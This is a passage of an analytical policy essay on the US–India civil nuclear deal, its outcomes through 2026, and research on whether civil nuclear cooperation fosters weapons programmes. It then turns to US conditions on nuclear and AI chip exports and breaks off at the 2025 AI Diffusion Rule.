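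Some critics also argued that the deal was illegal, because Article I of the NPT forbids helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make bombs "in any way". Tellis replied that Article III expressly allows sales under safeguards to countries outside the treaty, and that Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States had all supplied inspected Indian reactors. Almost any trade frees some resources for weapons, so a strict reading of Article I would also forbid selling India oil. This is a good legal answer but a less persuasive guide to policy, because imported uranium can replace India's own uranium much more directly than oil can.

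Supporters also argued that the deal would expand inspections. The U.S. Department of State (2006) emphasised that safeguards would cover a majority of India's reactors and all future civilian ones. Without the deal, only the six imported reactors would be inspected, because India was not going to accept comprehensive safeguards. Mian and colleagues' own figures give some support to this argument. Without the deal, uninspected reactors would soon have been producing about 2,200 kg of plutonium a year in their used fuel, and the separation plan would reduce that to 1,250 kg.

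However, the reduction would do little to limit India's arsenal. India had about 11.5 tonnes of such plutonium outside safeguards, most of it still in used fuel, and the six operating reactors due for inspection would add more than 4 tonnes before inspectors arrived. This plutonium is less suitable for weapons, but India reportedly used some in one of its 1998 tests. The stock would be enough for more than 1,300 bombs at 8 kg each. Inspecting more reactors could show that India was not misusing them, and it brought more Indian engineers into regular contact with the IAEA, but it could not reveal how many bombs India was making elsewhere.

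Only a limit on production could have stopped the substitution effect. Mian and colleagues argued that India's output of bomb material would stay near its existing level only if all the power reactors and the breeders came under safeguards. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the Bush administration had asked for the breeders and then dropped the demand. Tellis thought India would never have signed an agreement that ended its production of bomb material. He was probably right, given how firmly India refused inspection of the breeders alone.

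Pakistan asked Washington for the same deal, and Washington refused. In April 2006, before India had received any uranium under the agreement, the council that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, chaired by President Pervez Musharraf, said the agreement would let India make significant quantities of bomb material in uninspected reactors. It said Pakistan would meet its own needs for deterrence.

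## 2009 to 2026: what the US–India deal delivered

The 123 agreement entered into force on December 6, 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India's first benefit was uranium from suppliers outside the United States. Russian and French companies contracted to supply it within two months of Congress's approval, and 300 tonnes arrived from France in June 2009.

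India urgently needed imported uranium. Its power reactors ran at only 40 percent of capacity in 2008, according to *Nuclear Power in India* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. By July 2017, the 14 reactors using imported uranium were running at full rated power.

### Uranium and electricity

In March 2026 the Indian government told parliament that the country had imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium, in various forms, from financial year 2008–09 to 2024–25 (Daily Excelsior, *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*). That averages about 1,100 tonnes a year, almost four times what Indian mines were producing before the deal.

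| Tonnes delivered | Kazakhstan | Russia | Canada | Uzbekistan | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2014 | 2,100 | 2,058 | – | – | 300 |
| 2014–15 to 2016–17 | 2,207 | 830 | 1,485 | – | – |
| 2020–21 to 2024–25 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 600 | – |

The table leaves out 2017 to 2020. Its last row comes from the Department of Atomic Energy's *Uranium Imports* (2025) and seems to omit the enriched fuel that Russia makes for Russian-designed reactors in India. The department listed no purchases in 2021–22 or 2022–23, which suggests that India was drawing on a stockpile. A minister confirmed that India keeps one, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*. India had wanted such a reserve since the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur.

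Electricity from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25. Two reactors finished at about the same time show how much access to foreign fuel mattered. Rajasthan 5, which India had opened to inspection, started up in November 2009 on Russian uranium. Kaiga 4, which India had kept closed to inspection, could not use imported uranium. It joined the grid in January 2011, about 30 months late, because there was too little Indian uranium to run it.

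India is still adding suppliers. In July 2026 it signed the arrangement that allows Australian exports (World Nuclear News, *Australia agrees to export uranium to India*, 2026). The two countries had concluded the underlying agreement in 2014, and IANS links the long delay to concerns about safeguards (*Uranium deal with Australia lifts fuel hurdle for India’s nuclear power projects*, 2026). Neither government had announced a volume by September (Outlook Business, *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*). Kemelova (2026) reported a further Kazakh contract in November (*Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China*).

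The deal did much less to enlarge the nuclear industry. In 2007 Prime Minister Singh called a target of 20 gigawatts by 2020 "modest" and thought international cooperation could double it. Planners later aimed for 63 gigawatts by 2032. In 2026 India had 24 working reactors with a total capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, which supplied about 3 percent of its electricity. The government expected to reach about 22 gigawatts by 2031–32.

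Only two of the reactors completed since 2008 are foreign, the Russian units at Kudankulam, which India had ordered under a 1988 agreement. Russia is building four more there. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, blames the slow growth on high construction costs, difficulty acquiring land, unreliable component makers and an atomic energy department that habitually promised more than it could build.

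### The 2010 liability law

The United States expected to sell reactors to India. India had committed in writing in 2008 to buy them, and had also promised to join an international convention on compensation for nuclear accidents. Under that convention, the company operating a plant pays for an accident even if a supplier was at fault. Victims can claim from one company without first proving who caused the accident, and a reactor maker does not risk bankruptcy over a plant it sold decades earlier.

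*Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (Tellis 2023) describes how India ended up with a different rule. Singh's government introduced a bill that closely followed the convention. While parliament was debating it in 2010, a court ruling revived public anger over the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak from a chemical plant majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. This made protecting foreign suppliers very hard to defend. Singh lacked a majority of his own, and the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was hostile to the whole nuclear agreement.

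The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act made the operator pay first, up to 15 billion rupees (about $285 million). But section 17(b) let the operator recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Section 46 preserved claims under other Indian laws, so suppliers feared that victims could also sue them directly, with no upper limit.

The Indian government tried to reassure suppliers without changing the act. Rules issued in 2011 capped what an operator could claim from a supplier at the operator's own liability or the value of the contract, whichever was less. Officials published an explanation of the law in 2015 and set up an insurance pool, and India ratified the convention in 2016. Tellis argues that none of this could fully satisfy a private company, because Indian courts would decide who paid after a disaster, whatever the ministry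 had said beforehand. India had made a similar complaint about American promises of fuel.

GE Hitachi announced in September 2015 that it would not invest in India until the country's liability law matched international practice. Westinghouse kept negotiating over six AP1000 reactors. Protests in Gujarat helped push the project to Kovvada, on the east coast. The two governments hoped for a contract by June 2017, but none followed. The French plan for six large reactors at Jaitapur, which dates from 2009, also stalled, partly over liability.

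Russia kept building reactors in India because its state-owned supplier could rely on Moscow to absorb the risk, but India paid more. The approved cost of Kudankulam 3 and 4 was more than twice that of the first two units, an increase the World Nuclear Association attributes to liability. The law also slowed India's own reactors, because Indian component makers would not deliver without protection from claims.

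Liability explains why American companies held back in the early 2010s, but probably isn't the only reason they have sold nothing since. France's supplier is a state company too, and it also had unresolved financing problems. Large reactors are expensive, solar and wind power were becoming attractive alternatives, and in 2017 India approved ten reactors of its own 700-megawatt design.

### The SHANTI Act

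In December 2025 India's parliament, now led by the BJP, which had opposed Singh's bill, repealed the 2010 act and replaced it with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new act also lets private companies and joint ventures build, own and operate nuclear plants, activities that had been a state monopoly.

The Department of Atomic Energy opened a consultation on the detailed rules in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). Under the draft, as summarised in The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026), operators would have to hold insurance or other financial security until all used fuel had left the storage pool. Experts would review the liability limits every five years. A company could get approval in principle before choosing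 a site or a technology, then negotiate with reactor makers. A single licence would cover everything from construction to dismantling.

The most important condition for American companies is that the regulator in a foreign design's home country must have approved it, and a reactor of that type must already be running somewhere. The AP1000 should qualify, since several operate in China. The small modular reactors that other American companies hope to sell would have to wait until someone else had built one. *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the American industry was preparing detailed comments on the draft.

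Of the eight reactors under construction in India in October 2026, four were Russian, four were Indian and none was American. President Trump and Prime Minister Modi had reaffirmed the Kovvada project in February 2025, but the World Nuclear Association still lists the Kovvada reactors as proposals. The new law removes the supplier clause that American companies had complained about for fifteen years. If they still sell no reactors in India over the next few years, cost was probably a larger obstacle than the clause.

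### The inspection record

India kept its promise on inspections. It had placed all 14 reactors in the separation plan under safeguards by the end of 2014, as scheduled, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT*. The list of facilities under inspection then had 22 entries, including six facilities at the fuel complex in Hyderabad and two stores for used fuel at Tarapur. India's limited Additional Protocol has been in force since July 2014.

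The share of capacity open to inspection has probably grown since then. CAPSS (2026), a defence research centre in New Delhi, counts eight power reactors outside safeguards, with a total capacity of 2,400 megawatts, all running on Indian uranium. These are the same eight India excluded in 2006. The other 6,380 megawatts, 73 percent of the total, use imported fuel, which suppliers allow only in inspected facilities. The separation plan had promised 65 percent. CAPSS still counts 14 inspected reactors, but its capacity figures add up only if they include the three 700-megawatt units India has finished since 2020.

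This is a better result than some critics expected. Ahmed (2017), in *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, counted those new reactors among the ones that would stay closed to inspection. The separation plan would have allowed that, but closed reactors would have had to share India's scarce uranium, while open ones could run on imported fuel. The need for imported fuel seems to have brought new reactors under inspection without further negotiation.

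The deal did not have the same effect on the plants that matter most for weapons. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, a 2016 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Robertson and Carlson found that the separation plan left India with three groups of facilities instead of two: civilian and inspected, military, and civilian but uninspected. The third group includes the prototype breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which is meant to generate electricity.

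Beyond the substitution effect, Robertson and Carlson argue that some provisions of the safeguards agreement let India use inspected items to produce uninspected material. They suggest that India could renounce those options and put the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. In *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, Carlson (2018) calls the result of these provisions an "unverified grey zone" and concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that safeguarded material brings no military benefit. Both studies describe a weakness in the rules, not a detected case of India exploiting it.

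### Did the imports enlarge India's arsenal?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 at the start of 2025, an increase of six or seven a year. Mian and colleagues, the physicists who had calculated the possible substitution effect, estimated that India produced about seven bombs' worth of plutonium a year before the deal. The arsenal therefore seems to have grown at roughly the old rate, although the CIRUS reactor closed in 2010. If India had used all of the predicted uranium surplus for weapons from 2014 onwards, it could have made another 130 to 220 warheads by 2025.

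This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody outside India can count the warheads. Analysts estimate the number largely from how much plutonium the two known weapon reactors could have made and from the missiles and aircraft available to carry the bombs. Such an estimate would miss any plutonium India had obtained by removing fuel early from a power reactor. Ahmed similarly complains that most assessments count only weapon-grade plutonium, leaving out other material India could use.

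The predicted uranium surplus depended on the new mine at Nalgonda, which local opposition has held up. The World Nuclear Association gives Indian output in 2015 as only 385 tonnes, barely more than the closed reactors and the weapons programme needed, which would have left almost nothing for extra bombs. But a July 2015 report put annual production at a record 1,062 tonnes. If that was right, the surplus was far larger than the physicists had predicted.

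India appears to have used much of the domestic uranium freed by imports to generate electricity. By 2017 the eight reactors closed to international inspectors were running close to full power, after years when India did not have enough fuel for its whole fleet.

The breeder reactor, which accounted for more than half the increase in the most alarming early forecast, contributed nothing during this period. Its builders expected to start it in 2010, but it didn't sustain a chain reaction until April 2026, so that part of the forecast may only now become relevant.

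The growth of India's arsenal from about 65 warheads to 180 does not by itself show that the deal contributed. India had reason to build more weapons because of the Chinese and Pakistani arsenals, regardless of its civilian nuclear program, and it would probably have supplied its small weapon reactors with scarce uranium first even without the deal. The steady growth doesn't prove the critics wrong either, because they mostly warned that the deal would increase India's capacity to make weapons, and that capacity has increased.

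Ahmed's strongest example is a stock of about 5.1 tonnes of plutonium that India had separated from power-reactor fuel and kept outside safeguards. That would be enough for more than 600 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The World Nuclear Association's estimate for the end of 2014 was much lower, at 2.9 tonnes. India intends to use this plutonium mainly as breeder fuel, but Pakistani planners cannot verify what India will do with it.

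### Pakistan, China and the suppliers' group

The United States and the NSG both refused Pakistan an exemption like India's, citing its record of helping Iran, Libya and North Korea. The refusal was easy to justify because the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to all three. But it gave Pakistan a grievance that it has used in other negotiations.

One of those involves a treaty to end the production of bomb material, which India promised in 2005 to support. Ahmed explains that Pakistan cites India's uninspected plutonium as a reason to hold up the talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. A treaty that stopped production but left existing stocks alone would preserve India's advantage. Pakistan was expanding its own arsenal and might well have obstructed the talks anyway, but the deal gave it a respectable argument. India has so far not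 had to give up anything to keep its promise.

China has kept building power reactors in Pakistan despite the NSG's rule on comprehensive safeguards, without ever seeking an exemption like India's from the other members. Chinese reactor sales to Pakistan began in the 1990s, so the US–India deal did not cause them. But the deal made them harder to oppose, because Washington had just persuaded the NSG to waive the same rule for India, a US partner.

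India applied to join the NSG in May 2016. Membership would do little to expand the nuclear trade already open to India, but it would give India a vote on future rules and, since the group works by consensus, the power to keep Pakistan out. China replied that members should first agree on criteria for admitting any state outside the NPT. The group put off a decision that June and had still not made one in late 2024. Carlson thought consensus unlikely unless India amended its separation plan and safeguards agreement, so China's resistance may not be the only obstacle.

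### Closer ties with Washington

Tellis, who had helped with the negotiations, wrote in 2023 that the agreement had transformed relations between the two countries in diplomacy, defence and advanced technology, while the non-proliferation system had survived. India obtained American weapons and easier export licences, and the US removed Indian organisations from its trade blacklist. It is hard to say how much of this the deal caused, because China's growing power also gave both governments reasons to cooperate. But the ban on nuclear trade had been a central Indian complaint for three decades, and ending it removed an obvious obstacle to cooperation.

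India's access to other technology remained incomplete. Tellis complains that the United States still routinely refused licences for goods with only a remote connection to India's nuclear weapons or missiles, including advanced computing, X-ray equipment and parts for commercial space launches. American officials were still applying rules written when the United States wanted to restrain India, although it now wanted to strengthen the country.

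Jaffer (2019), writing from a research institute in Islamabad, judges the deal much more harshly in *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*. She argues that civilian trade was a cover for building India up against China, and that India's military programme benefits from the imported material at the expense of stability in South Asia. Tellis describes a similar motive. He writes that Washington came to see Indian nuclear weapons as an asset in balancing China, and he wants Washington to stop obstructing improvements to them. He and Jaffer disagree mainly about whether a stronger Indian arsenal is a good thing.

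The United States now has little nuclear trade to withhold if India tests another weapon, because American companies have built no reactors there since the deal. Tellis doubted in 2024 that Washington would try to cut off supplies. If it did, India could draw on its fuel reserve and buy from other countries, including Uzbekistan and Niger, which do not belong to the NSG.

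## 2009 to 2026: studies of whether civil nuclear cooperation restrains weapons programmes

Nobody can observe how many warheads India would have built without imported uranium, so political scientists have compared many countries over several decades. Two prominent studies reached conflicting results. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that governments that received civil nuclear help were more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek them.

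### Fuhrmann: help makes the bomb cheaper

Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security.

Fuhrmann argues that a country with trained nuclear engineers and a working reactor can make a bomb more cheaply than one starting from nothing. Most governments will never want to, but one that feels threatened by a neighbour may be tempted by a project it would otherwise have ruled out as too expensive. He illustrates this with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

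Fuhrmann also finds that the type of help made little difference. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor, which suppliers usually consider harmless, raised the risk of a weapons programme. He concludes that the United States and other major suppliers should reconsider whether to assist foreign nuclear programmes at all. If he is right, exchanging technology for safeguards has a basic flaw, because inspecting nuclear material such as plutonium does not restrict how engineers use what they have learned.

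Four critics responded in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had published research linking the spread of nuclear weapons to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If only sensitive help is dangerous, a government can sell reactors and refuse to sell centrifuges. Members of the NSG try to do roughly this, but it isn't enough if Fuhrmann is right.

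Aid from the IAEA raises a similar problem. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that Miller cites, linked the agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle (preparing reactor fuel and handling it after use) to a greater likelihood that a country would seek weapons. This fits Fuhrmann's theory, but it also fits Kroenig's, since fuel-cycle help is the civilian aid closest to bomb-making.

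### Miller: power reactors and the bomb

Miller asked a narrower question about nuclear energy programmes, which he defined as having a power reactor in operation or under construction. He left out research reactors. He counted a country as pursuing weapons if it had taken an important step towards them, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology with no other use.

By this definition, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include several in dangerous regions, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys. The total is somewhat high, because seven of the 28 inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished building theirs.

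Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had one before it began: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Some of these five are doubtful cases. Iran had stopped work on its reactor at Bushehr by the time it began its weapons programme, during the war with Iraq. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before its pursuit began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

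Miller then compared the yearly rates at which countries started weapons programmes, treating each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation. Multiplying each rate by the number of observations it covers gives the number of new programmes.

| Country's situation | Observations | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | New programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
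| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

The first two rows suggest that power reactors make no difference or slightly reduce the risk. The last two suggest the opposite, since the rate is more than twice as high when reactors under construction are included. The p-value for the second comparison is 0.10, so if energy programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

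Rich industrial countries can more easily afford both power stations and bombs, so Miller next used regressions to separate the effect of energy programmes from other influences. He ran nine versions, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. The first set controlled only for the passage of time. The second added wealth and industrial capacity, and the third added political conditions such as rivalries, recent military disputes and alliances with nuclear powers. In seven of the nine versions, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically distinguishable from zero.

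The estimate for the broadest measure depended heavily on the controls. With only time taken into account, having an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7 (a coefficient of 1.0). Adding wealth and industrial capacity cut the multiplier to 1.4. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by 7.2. The result without economic controls also depended on Iran. Leaving out that one country reduced the multiplier to about 2.1 (a coefficient of 0.76) and raised the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

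Miller is right that these figures do not support a strong link, but they do not rule out a modest one. Suppose a country's risk of starting a weapons programme is 0.2 percent a year, and an energy programme multiplies that risk by 1.4. The risk over 30 years would then rise from about 6 percent to 8 percent. Across dozens of countries, that could mean an extra nuclear-armed state, but a data set with fifteen new weapons programmes is far too small to detect an effect of this size.

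There are even fewer cases for the next step, from pursuing weapons to getting them. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes succeeded (44 percent), compared with three of the eight without (38 percent). Miller put North Korea in the second group because work on the power reactors promised in the Agreed Framework had stopped before its first nuclear test. That classification is debatable, and moving North Korea to the first group widens the gap to 50 percent with an energy programme and 29 percent without.

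### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what each study counted. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which can cover anything from a training course to a power station, while Miller counted power reactors that were at least under construction. CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's first bomb, came from the kind of cooperation Fuhrmann studied, but it was a research reactor, so it does not count as an energy programme in Miller's study.

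Fuhrmann's data also include more than twenty countries that signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. These include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are all on Miller's list of countries that pursued the bomb without an energy programme. The same country can therefore support both findings. Iraq, for example, received civil nuclear help and sought nuclear weapons but never had a nuclear power station.

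Together, the studies suggest that small amounts of help may be riskier than large ones. A research reactor and a few dozen trained physicists give a government useful knowledge but little to lose. A fleet of power stations gives it more knowledge, but makes it dependent on foreign fuel and attracts more attention from foreign intelligence agencies. Miller offers this as a possible explanation of the difference, though neither study tested it directly.

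The studies are of limited use for judging deals with countries that already have nuclear weapons. Miller's main comparison excludes each country for the years its weapons programme was under way, so the results do not show whether imported uranium helped India's arsenal grow after 2008, or what American reactors did for China.

### Detection and dependence

Miller argues that the link is weak because governments worried about it from the start and worked to prevent it. He describes two ways a nuclear energy programme can hold back a weapons programme.

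The first is that outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons programme. A country building power reactors buys equipment from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the purchases. Its reactors and research centres are visible, and safeguards usually bring in inspectors. Miller tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in fifteen countries. Other researchers had already compared these assessments with what historians later learned.

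| Country assessed | Underestimated | About right | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 15% | 37% | 48% |
| Neither | 52% | 33% | 15% |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a country's weapons programme if it had power reactors, but they were hardly more likely to be right, because the reactors mostly made them more suspicious. That suspicion still helps prevent proliferation, because pressure can begin early. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without one. The sample of intelligence assessments may be skewed, since governments choose which ones to declassify and may prefer to keep their worst failures secret.

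A government that wants a bomb and fears discovery may do better without a civilian programme, as Iraq's case suggests. In 1983 the CIA could not identify an Iraqi weapons programme and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a large power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was instead turning to secret enrichment, which does not need a reactor.

The second restraint is that sanctions do more harm to a country that relies on nuclear power. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes. A government that seeks weapons therefore risks losing the fuel for its power stations.

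Taiwan started a weapons programme and an energy programme before 1980. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy, and the United States supplied its enriched uranium. When the United States objected to its nuclear activities in 1977, most officials at a meeting in Taiwan said they had to accept the American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity. South Korea faced a similar threat. Canada also said it would not supply power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

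Sweden came to depend on American nuclear fuel almost by accident. It began its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, since reactors that generated electricity would also produce plutonium. By 1963 its engineers had concluded that light-water reactors using American enriched uranium would be cheaper than reactors running on natural uranium. The United States was keeping the price of enriched uranium low to encourage that choice, and the fuel came with American safeguards. Sweden had other reasons for deciding against a bomb, but each step towards cheaper electricity made a weapons programme harder.

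These are favourable cases for Miller's theory, as he acknowledges. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defence, and American officials threatened to withdraw that protection as well as the fuel. It is hard to know how much the threat to cut off nuclear supplies would have achieved alone.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. France chose reactors that made plutonium well suited to weapons and ran on natural uranium, so it did not need foreign fuel, and Washington never threatened it with sanctions. South Africa faced sanctions, but they were also a response to apartheid, and its leaders doubted that giving up the bomb would end them. The United States punished India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when it had other priorities. Dependence on foreign nuclear supplies restrained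 a government only if the supplier was willing to cut them off and the government believed that forgoing weapons would keep them coming.

### Problems of cause and effect

A country that wants a bomb may sign cooperation agreements or build reactors to prepare for one. France and Sweden both designed their energy programmes with weapons in mind. In such cases the wish for a bomb leads to the civilian programme, and a simple comparison would get cause and effect backwards. Miller tried to reduce the problem by checking whether a country had a power reactor in the year before its weapons programme began. This shows which came first, but does not help much if a government planned the bomb several years in advance.

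Suppliers also choose their customers. In another study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that governments give nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to befriend the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. The first two groups include many countries with dangerous neighbours. Such countries are more likely both to receive help and to want a bomb, so the two would be correlated even if the help had no effect on whether they wanted one.

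This selection can also work in the other direction. If suppliers refuse to build power stations for the most worrying governments, countries with energy programmes will look safer than they would if suppliers sold to everyone. Miller found only one clear case where such refusals succeeded, in Libya, and considers the problem small. But governments that choose nuclear power may differ from others in ways nobody has measured, and researchers cannot assign reactors at random to rule this out.

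This difficulty is worse for researchers who study the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Some governments joined because they did not want nuclear weapons anyway. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies or the prospect of nuclear technology. A third group joined under one leader, and a later leader regretted it. All of them have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which members the treaty restrained.

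Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best attempt to solve this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty, then compared similar countries inside and outside it. They found that members had an estimated 1.1 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.7 percent for non-members. This is substantial evidence that the treaty works, and hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But the groups could differ greatly in how many governments secretly want a bomb, which is the kind of difference governments try hardest to conceal.

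All these studies also measure success by whether a country pursued or built a bomb, which leaves out countries that stopped just short. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He argues that such countries cannot start a nuclear war, and that some might have gone further without the pressure he describes. That is a fair defence of the policy, but a country such as Japan is still much closer to a bomb than one that only buys fuel.

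### The United Arab Emirates and the "gold standard"

A supplier has less influence over a dependent customer if that customer can buy elsewhere. The agreements the United States has negotiated since 2009 show how this affects their terms.

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, the promise was binding. If the UAE breaks it, the United States can end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region, and in 2010 a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard".

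The UAE chose a South Korean group to build its reactors in December 2009, the month the agreement took effect. The South Korean design used American technology, so the project still needed American approval even though American companies had lost the sale. The UAE was also an unusually willing customer, because it had no enrichment plant to give up and wanted to reassure other governments about its intentions.

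Other countries were less willing to accept these conditions, and in December 2013 the Obama administration said it would decide case by case whether to require them. Vietnam's 2014 agreement includes only a statement in the preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, had already observed that American efforts to stop the spread of fuel-making were hardly "steadfast", but thought that holding to the gold standard might still make policy sounder.

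Miller recommends against insisting on the gold standard. He argues that it sends customers to suppliers such as Russia, which do not ask for it, and that the United States then loses the influence that comes with supplying them. He would rely on diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to stop enrichment. By 2017 American companies had won only four export orders among the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide, so the United States already had little market share to lose.

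### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia had better alternatives than the UAE did. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the United States declared that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. *U.S.–Saudi Joint Declaration Opens New Opportunities for U.S. Nuclear Energy Exports* (Giamo, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia was already taking bids for two large reactors at Duwaiheen. The four bidders were state-owned companies from China, Russia, France and South Korea. American companies could not export a reactor there without a 123 agreement, so a long argument over enrichment would have kept them out of the competition while their rivals negotiated.

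In September 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that the Trump administration had recently sent Congress the final text of the agreement, which permits enrichment. Kerr and Nikitin's list of agreements, updated on September 3, did not yet include it. An ordinary 123 agreement can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses.

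Supporters think that a weaker agreement is better than none. A group of non-proliferation experts argued in a letter to Congress, published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, that American conditions would hinder any future Saudi weapons programme. This is Miller's argument about dependence, and it is strongest if Saudi Arabia buys American reactors and fuel. It is much weaker if Saudi Arabia signs the agreement but buys its reactors elsewhere and builds an enrichment plant, because enrichment would reduce the dependence that is supposed to restrain the country.

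It is also uncertain whether more American sales would raise standards. *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Russia and China have strong reasons to prevent accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons, and belong to most of the same agreements as the United States. Russia has a long-standing policy of supplying fuel and taking it back after use, which leaves the customer with no spent fuel to reprocess for plutonium.

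Competition has weakened the extra conditions that the United States seeks on its own more than the rules that suppliers share. All the main reactor exporters belong to the NSG, so Saudi Arabia cannot easily escape comprehensive safeguards by changing supplier. The shared rules have exceptions, notably India's exemption and China's sales to Pakistan. However, no rule obliges Russia, China, France or South Korea to join the United States in demanding that a customer give up enrichment, so a customer that objects can buy from one of them.

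The United States still has influence outside the nuclear market, through trade, finance, arms sales and military protection. For example, it persuaded many other countries to join the sanctions that brought Iran to the 2015 deal. Using such pressure on Saudi Arabia would endanger other American interests, and the Trump administration evidently did not think a ban on enrichment was worth that risk.

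The concession could spread to the UAE. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE can ask to reopen its own.

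## 2022 to 2026: what the United States has asked for in return for AI chips

When the United States tried to make other countries give up enrichment, American companies had recently won only a handful of reactor orders abroad. The United States started with far more leverage in AI chips. In 2022 Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market, and no foreign company sold anything comparable. The United States could have demanded a great deal in return for its technology, but at first it did not offer China any terms.

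The controls of October 7, 2022 restricted exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A later rule, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes the more ambitious aim of preventing certain foreign military and intelligence services from becoming able to develop advanced AI and weapons modelling themselves. In 2023 the bureau tightened the technical limits, covered more countries and required licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

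Under the 2022 controls, China could not regain access to American AI chips by opening a data centre to inspectors or by accepting a limit on its use of AI. In 1985, by contrast, Congress had told China which conditions had to be met before the United States would export reactors to it. The 2022 controls were more like nuclear suppliers' refusal to sell enrichment plants. Those suppliers, however, usually offered fuel and power stations instead, while the United States offered China no comparable substitute for the chips.

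### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration made an offer, though not to China. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the recipient had accepted.

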